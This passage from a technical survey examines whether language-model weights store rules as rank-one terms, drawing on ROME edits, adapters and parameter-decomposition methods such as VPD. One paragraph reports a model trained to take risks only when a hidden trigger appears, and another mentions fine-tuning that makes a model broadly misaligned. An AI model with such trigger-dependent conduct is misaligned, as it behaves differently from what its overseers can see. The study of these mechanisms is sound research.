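A rank-one change stores a rule if it adds a link between condition and output that the model lacked, and switches a rule on if it only makes other weights that already contain the link more active. Many cases are mixed. When ROME edits a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris, the edit stores the new pairing, but later layers could already turn the value vector into the word "Paris".

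Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tested whether a rank-64 adapter trained in one layer of Gemma 3 12B switches on only for certain text. They recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Although the adapter could add vectors in 64 independent directions, nearly all of them lay along the same line, even in the unrelated passage.

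The adapter added a nearly constant vector. A rank-one adapter can do this if d has nearly the same dot product with every input. For example, d = (0.5, 0) has a dot product of 1 with both (2, 1) and (2, −1). In general, the least-squares choice of d is C⁻¹μ, up to scale, where μ is the average input. This is the editing formula with the average key in place of a particular key, so the change applies to every input.

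Wang and colleagues then trained constant vectors directly. On tasks without a hidden trigger, these did at least as well as the adapters. Bozoukov and colleagues found much the same for self-description, where trained vectors scored 87 per cent on insecure code and 61 to 66 per cent on the word games. In these cases, the weight change does not need to contain a detailed condition, so whatever distinguishes one question from another must be in the rest of the model.

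One model was trained to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding a vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, still produced this conditional behaviour on new prompts similar to the training examples. Wang and colleagues suspected that the vector caused existing attention layers to detect the trigger. When they restored the original attention queries at the last token in all later layers, the trigger stopped working. This is good, though preliminary, evidence that the model's other weights made the behaviour depend on the trigger.

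Other tasks are harder to classify. In one, the model learned the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and then answered questions about the real city behind the codename. The researchers added a trained vector only at the codename, so they chose where it applied. The vector had to store which city the codename meant, but the model already knew the facts about that city. In the same kind of task with functions instead of cities, repeated training runs produced quite different vectors that all worked, so even if they all activate the same knowledge, more than one vector can do so.

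Training an adapter on information that the frozen model cannot contain can show whether the adapter stores it. Tan and colleagues did this by planting random secrets in the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit secrets, while a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO stored none, because the model rarely guessed a secret and so never received a reward for it. In a separate arithmetic task, the two methods reached the same accuracy, but ordinary fine-tuning stored about three times as much information about its training examples, much of it therefore unnecessary for the skill.

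Another test is to replace the frozen model. Tan and colleagues found that rank-one adapters stored slightly more random data on a randomly initialised network than on a pretrained one (2.24 against 2.09 bits per parameter) when training could also adjust the scale of the network's output. This kind of memorisation therefore does not need existing knowledge. A random network cannot be used to test misalignment because it cannot write coherent answers. A fairer comparison would use two models whose pretraining differed only in whether it included text by or about malicious characters. If the same adapter training made only one of them broadly misaligned, the behaviour would depend on what that model had learned before fine-tuning.

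Researchers could also leave the adapter in place and disable the later weights they suspect produce the behaviour, as Wang and colleagues did with attention. Or they could vary the number of arbitrary cases that a behaviour covers. If a rank-one adapter stores the cases, it should eventually reach its capacity, as low-rank adapters did with telephone numbers. If it switches on a rule the model already has, it should work about as well for a thousand cases as for ten.

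## Decomposing trained weights into rank-one parts

Edits and adapters add to a network's weights, so they give only indirect evidence about how the network stored rules beforehand. Splitting the trained weights tests the storage claim more directly, but requires a way to choose among the infinitely many possible splits.

### Singular value decomposition and loss curvature

The standard choice is the singular value decomposition,

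W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with perpendicular input directions v, perpendicular output vectors u, and sizes σ that run from largest to smallest. The first r terms add up to the closest rank-r approximation of W. Youssef and colleagues relied on this to find ROME edits, which are unusually large. Ordinary rules have no such advantage, and the right angles cause trouble.

Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has learned two rules. One reads the direction (1, 0) and writes to the first output, and the other reads (0.6, 0.8) and writes to the second, so the weight matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its larger singular term reads (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two rules' directions, and writes equally to both outputs. The smaller term reads (0.45, −0.89) and writes to the outputs with opposite signs. The larger term thus holds what the rules have in common, and the smaller term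 holds the difference between them. Without the smaller term, the layer produces (0.8, 0.8) for either rule's input direction and no longer distinguishes the rules.

The decomposition also returns at most as many terms as the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is fewer, so it cannot separate rules in superposition. Because it uses only the weights, its largest term may respond to a direction along which real inputs hardly vary.

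In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split weights by loss curvature, which depends on the data. Curvature is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A common approximation computes it from the key covariance C and a similar matrix G for the gradients at the layer's output. Each eigenvector v of C, paired with an eigenvector u of G, gives a rank-one direction uvᵀ, whose curvature is roughly the product of the two eigenvalues. Weights that only help a model recite one memorised passage strongly affect the loss on that passage but have little effect on the average loss, so they should lie along directions of low average curvature.

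Removing the low-curvature part of the weights made language models recite much less memorised text. It also made them worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, while logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text held up. Facts therefore seem to depend on narrowly used directions more than reasoning does. The edit removes a large block of directions at once, so the result does not show that each fact has its own direction. Like singular terms, these directions must be perpendicular, so they can blend overlapping rules.

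### Parameter decomposition in toy models

Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights into parts, not necessarily orthogonal, so that each input needs only a few of them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD starts from the idea that a network does not need everything it has learned on every input. If a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, changing its weights along some direction in the space of all its weights should matter only for inputs that use that fact. The researchers expected such a direction to involve many neurons and possibly several layers, so their unit of storage is broader than a rank-one subspace of one layer.

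APD trains a set of components to add up to the original weights. On each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, then trains the few with the largest contributions to reproduce the output by themselves. It also penalises the ranks of those few components, summed over all matrices.

The researchers tested APD on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One compresses its inputs into fewer dimensions than there are input features and then reconstructs them:

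x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The correct decomposition of the first network has one component per feature, which is the column of W that represents that feature. The second network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads such functions over several layers. APD reportedly recovered the known mechanisms in all three, with a small error. The third result counts against the rank-one hypothesis as stated, because a correct component in that network spans more than one matrix.

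APD could in principle return components of any rank, although its penalty favoured low ranks. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), fixed the rank of each piece at one. It also replaced the gradient estimates of each piece's importance with learned scores, and tested those scores by removing unimportant pieces at random.

A toy model used to test SPD shows the effect of fixing the rank at one. The network compresses five features into two dimensions, passes them through a 2 × 2 identity matrix, and expands them to five again. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reports that the decomposition correctly finds one subcomponent per feature in the compressing and expanding matrices, and splits the identity matrix into two subcomponents that are always active. The true mechanism in the identity matrix has rank two, but the method can only represent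 it as two rank-one pieces, and the division is arbitrary. SPD and its successors thus impose rank one instead of discovering it, although they can show that a rule needs several pieces.

### How VPD splits a matrix

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in April 2026, extends SPD to a complete language model. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Λ₁d₁ᵀ + Λ₂d₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

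where Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to account for. Training pushes Δ towards zero and treats it as something the network never needs. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix, which leaves room for rules in superposition. For example, a feed-forward matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has rank 768 at most, but the researchers gave it 3,072 subcomponents.

A second network, trained at the same time, assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g at every token. A score of 0 means that one should be able to remove the subcomponent there, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. A score of 1 means that it has to stay. VPD tests these scores by multiplying each subcomponent by a number

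m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, m is also 1 and the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, m equals r, so the subcomponent can take any strength. The method runs the language model with the altered matrices and measures the KL divergence between its predictions and the original ones, which is zero if they are identical.

Part of the training draws r at random. In another part, an adversary adjusts r by gradient ascent to make the predictions as bad as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues added the adversary because, when they trained with random removal alone, they could later find removals of supposedly unimportant pieces that made the model's predictions worse than random predictions.

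Two penalties keep the description short. One is the penalty on frequent use described earlier. The other is the sum of gᵖ over all scores g, where p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. When p is 2, ten scores of 0.1 add 0.1 to the penalty, while a single score of 1 adds 1. When p is 0.4, the ten small scores add about 4, and the single score still adds 1. Relying on a few subcomponents and setting the rest to zero therefore gives a lower penalty late in training.

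The scoring network matters for the hypothesis because it contains part of the description of when each rule applies. It receives the inputs to all the decomposed matrices at every token of the passage, including later tokens. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, 19 times as many as the matrices it scores. A subcomponent's direction d determines how strongly it responds to an input, but whether that response matters can depend on the rest of the network and the rest of the text.

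### Results for a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their four-layer model on the Pile, a large collection of text, and decomposed all 24 of its attention and feed-forward matrices. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still alive at the end, meaning their average importance exceeded one in a million. Processing a typical token required 205 of these surviving subcomponents, about 2 per cent. The number varied by layer, from 19 per token in the second layer to 92 in the last.

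The table compares the model's loss on new text with different subcomponents left on. For scale, the last column gives how much of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss, as a share of the total.

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Share of training needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
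| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents together reproduce the model closely, but those marked as important on each input perform only as well as the model did after about a tenth of its training. This is respectable for this kind of method. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the only comparable published figure is 10 per cent, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder. Still, the subcomponents marked as important leave out much of what the model learned.

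The missing part could include many rare associations. By the threshold for random keys described earlier, one 768 × 768 matrix could hold nearly 29,000 associations, while the whole decomposition has fewer than 10,000 live subcomponents. Either the model learned far fewer separate rules than its matrices could hold, or many rules share subcomponents, or the decomposition leaves out rare rules. The published results do not show which explanation is correct.

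An adversarial search for harmful removals reveals a more serious gap. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160, by which point the predictions bore no useful relation to the original ones. Removing some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents together can therefore ruin the model's predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be the wrong goal because of the small interference errors described earlier. That is fair, but those errors probably explain only part of the failure, since the adversary had to use the same removals for 128 passages at once. The researchers suspect that much greater robustness is possible.

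Other tests suggest that the method finds structure in the model. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, and between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in use each time, by a stricter count that includes only those active at least once per million tokens. They did the same with transcoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to imitate a layer using a few active features at a time. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number provided, as broad features split into narrower ones. Subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. In the interpretability test, a language model had to pick out the one text that did not activate a given subcomponent from several that did.

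Repeating the decomposition from a different random start gave only partial agreement. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reports average cosine similarities of 0.51 for the input directions and 0.48 for the output vectors, after matching each subcomponent with its closest counterpart. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions would agree far less, but a one-to-one correspondence between rules and subcomponents should give values close to 1. Some of the mismatch may be harmless, because each run can split the same mechanism of rank two or more into different rank-one pieces.

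### How many subcomponents predict "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents necessary for this prediction when an adversary can alter the others, and kept 150. Two routes through these subcomponents contribute most to the prediction.

One route carries the princess's gender. In the first layer, a subcomponent of the first feed-forward matrix responds to "princess" and feeds a subcomponent of the second matrix, which is active for female names and text about women, but also in other contexts, including scientific ones. In the last layer, an attention value subcomponent picks up this information at "princess", and an output subcomponent uses it at "lost" to make "her" more likely. Removing only that output subcomponent from the full model changed the top prediction to "his". The other route starts from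 the verb "lost" and makes pronouns of this kind more likely in general.

Six subcomponents from these routes were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895 with everything else switched off, which is higher than in the full model. The same six also produced "her" after "The lady lost". They are not the complete circuit for this rule, because the probability fell below 0.0005 once the adversary could turn other subcomponents partly back on. The six can raise the probability of "her" but cannot suppress the parts of the network that favour other words. Even the set of 150 is incomplete, since the adversary could still lower its probability for "her" to 0.443.

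For "The prince lost", the researchers found 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the set for the princess. A minimal set of six was again enough to produce the right pronoun. When they ran the princess sentence with these six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". The male pronoun therefore seems to be the default, and information about a female subject overrides it. If so, the network does not store "princess, her" and "prince, his" as two parallel entries.

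Neither count directly refutes the storage claim, because the claim concerns rules within one layer and this behaviour is a chain of such rules. Each rule in the chain could still be stored in a single term. But the claim fails for the behaviour as a whole, because even the six subcomponents of the small set lie in six different weight matrices, and one of them also serves other purposes.

The adversarial search kept a similar number of subcomponents, 158, for closing a bracket. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Removing two feed-forward subcomponents in the last two layers lowered this to 0.046. The model then gave more probability to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket, so it still predicted a closing symbol but of the wrong kind. The network therefore has at least two rules where a reader would describe one, the first for the need to close a bracket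 and the second for its shape.

### Editing a subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent holds a rule, changing its output vector should change the rule's consequence but not its condition. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found six subcomponents in one feed-forward matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one of the six and tried to make the model complete every emoticon with "o", for a surprised face.

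The edit keeps the subcomponent's input direction d and replaces its output vector Λ with −αû, where û is the direction that raises the probability of "o" and α sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because the subcomponent's dot product with an emoticon's first character is negative. ROME also makes a rank-one change to the weights, but it adds a new term along C⁻¹k∗, while this edit rewrites a term that the decomposition found in the trained weights.

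The edit made "o" much more likely in the intended places, with some side effects elsewhere. For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix. An adapter trained on 10 examples caused less disturbance than the manual edit within 20 tokens of an emoticon, but more in text overall. One trained on 947 examples caused less disturbance than the manual edit in both cases.

This demonstration is useful, but Bushnaq and colleagues chose a favourable case. They say they picked the task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons. Six subcomponents respond to emoticons, but they had to change only one, because a strong enough new output can override the other five. The edit confirms that d picks out the right condition, but it doesn't show that this subcomponent alone was responsible for the original completions, just as a successful ROME edit doesn't show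 where a fact was stored.

### Shared terms and divided mechanisms

The decomposition provides evidence against the one-to-one claim. Some subcomponents seem to have two roles, one for each sign of the dot product with d. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as a fault in the decomposition and penalize frequent use to correct it.

The remedy can work only for some pairs of keys. Suppose d is (1, 0), one computation uses the key (1, 1), and the other uses (−1, 1). Then d is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), each of which responds to only one of the keys, so two subcomponents can replace the shared one. If the keys are exact opposites, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), no such split exists, because any direction that responds to one also responds to the other. The two rules then share a term in the matrix under any decomposition.

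Attention gives the clearest examples of behaviour that depends on more than one subcomponent. In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent is important on 96.7 per cent of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8 per cent. Their combined effect on the attention score is strongest at short distances, so they make the model attend to the tokens it has just read. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that had relied on it.

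The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This second pair makes the model attend to the last boundary in the text. The query subcomponent therefore takes part in two behaviours, each of which also needs its own key subcomponent.

Another query subcomponent in that layer responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It responds about as strongly in "she is" as in "it is", but it usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, because it pairs mainly with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one chiefly for "there". If neither key subcomponent responds, the query's response makes no difference. Describing this rule from the query's input direction alone would therefore give the wrong condition.

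A defender of the hypothesis could treat each pair as the unit. For one attention head and one distance between tokens, the query and key matrices combine into a single matrix, and each pair of subcomponents contributes a rank-one term to it:

(u_q·R u_k) d_q d_kᵀ.

Here R is a rotation that depends on the distance. The claim holds up better when restated for the combined matrix, because "at a verb, look back for 'it'" is now one term. But the terms are no longer independent pieces of the weights. Removing a query subcomponent from the model removes every pair it belongs to, so the researchers had to remove single pairs from the calculated attention scores instead.

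A mechanism can also span several subcomponents that are active together. Bushnaq and colleagues group such subcomponents by choosing the grouping that gives the shortest description of which groups are active. One group concerns left angle brackets and includes one subcomponent in the second layer's value matrix and two in the third layer's. If "notice an open angle bracket" is one rule, it is spread over two matrices and uses two subcomponents in one of them.

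How many groups there are depends on a setting α that determines how heavily the method penalises large groups. If two subcomponents are equally common, the method merges them when

α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log₂ n) / 2,

where c is the probability that one is important given that the other is, and n is the number of groups. With 10,000 groups, two subcomponents that coincide half the time merge if α is below about 6.6. If they coincide 90 per cent of the time, the limit is about 60. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, so the grouping does not provide the independent count of rules that a test of the one-to-one claim requires.

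### Copying a token and recalling a sport

Before VPD, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to sequences of text in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They trained a two-layer, attention-only network on sequences in which a special token appears once somewhere in the sequence and again at the end. The network has to repeat whatever followed the special token the first time. In the known solution, the first layer marks the token that follows the special one, and the second layer finds the marked token and copies it.

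The decomposition recovered both steps. The query and key matrices in both layers needed one subcomponent each, as did the first layer's value matrix. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith think this is because the matrix has to convey which of 128 possible tokens to copy, and one direction cannot carry that information clearly enough. The 11 subcomponents match neither way of counting the rule "copy the token after the marker", as a single rule or as 128 associations, one for each token.

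Christensen and Smith also compared SPD with an approximation that keeps only a few singular terms of each matrix. Even in this very simple network, SPD needed fewer terms to match the original predictions. This result supports choosing terms by their effect on the output rather than their size.

In a second experiment, they decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and the other about Tiger Woods playing golf, and found 96 active subcomponents. In the first feed-forward layer, two responded only to parts of "Kobe Bryant" and one only to "Woods". Suppressing these directions in the original model made the right sport much less likely and had little effect on the other sentence. For Bryant, the strongest effect required removing one direction at his first name and another at his surname. The model still produced "Tiger Woods" when prompted for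 the most famous athlete in golf.

Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the network stored these facts, in a much earlier layer than the tracing experiments on GPT-2 XL had indicated. A simpler explanation is that the subcomponent only helps the model recognise the name, which would produce the same result because the model cannot look up a sport for a person it has not identified. Checking other facts about the same athlete would help to distinguish the two explanations. The data also contained only two sentences, so it did little to constrain what the directions did on other text.

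### Decomposing only selected inputs

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* introduced targeted decomposition in July 2026. The method addresses that weakness by training on two streams of data, chosen inputs and general text. On the chosen inputs, rank-one subcomponents must reproduce the model's output on their own. On general text, the method adds back a remainder of any rank, which contains everything the model does not need for the chosen inputs. It also penalises subcomponents that become active on general text when they are not needed, which favours directions specific to the chosen inputs.

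In one experiment, the researchers applied it to CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, using the same four-layer model as Bushnaq and colleagues. They found 1,638 subcomponents with about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model built from these alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but its divergence was at least 2 on every other language they tried. Many of the subcomponents were also used for other kinds of text. A smaller number were specific to CSS, including one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing these CSS-specific subcomponents made the model worse at CSS and left its performance on other languages almost unchanged.

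The closest thing to a test of storage used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model had learned to complete two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". A targeted decomposition for the two prompts found 248 subcomponents. Some mattered only for numpy, some only for pandas, and others for both. When the researchers removed those specific to one completion, the model could no longer produce it, but its predictions on other text hardly changed. A decomposition trained on the two prompts alone also reproduced the completions, but removing its subcomponents made the model's predictions on other text much worse.

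The researchers then swapped the two associations. They took a numpy subcomponent and a pandas subcomponent in one attention value matrix, and another such pair in a feed-forward matrix of the same layer. Within each pair, they exchanged the output vectors, adjusting for scale, and left the input directions unchanged. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in ordinary code, and its predictions elsewhere rarely changed. The researchers tried the swap only on these two pairs, which they had selected in advance as promising.

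This is better evidence for storage than a ROME edit, because the directions came from the trained weights and nothing in the method required them to be interchangeable. It supports a version of the claim in which an association occupies a few rank-one terms in more than one matrix. The exchange used two terms for each association, but the complete set specific to each prompt was larger.

The small number of terms is less impressive given how short the two prompts are. They have three tokens each and share the first, so each matrix receives only five different keys. Five rank-one terms are always enough to reproduce what a matrix does to five keys, whatever the network has learned. In the four-layer model, a targeted decomposition of the same prompts found 77 subcomponents, or about three per matrix, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same inputs. The researchers attribute part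 of the difference to merging, since nothing in the method favors keeping two subcomponents separate if they always act together on the chosen inputs.

The toy model with the identity matrix shows the same effect. When the researchers targeted one of its five features, the method returned a single rank-one piece of the matrix. When they targeted three, it recovered the whole rank-two matrix. A rule can therefore appear to have rank one because the data contained only one case of it. Finding the rank a rule needs requires inputs that cover its cases widely enough for their keys to differ, and two memorised lines of code do not provide that coverage.
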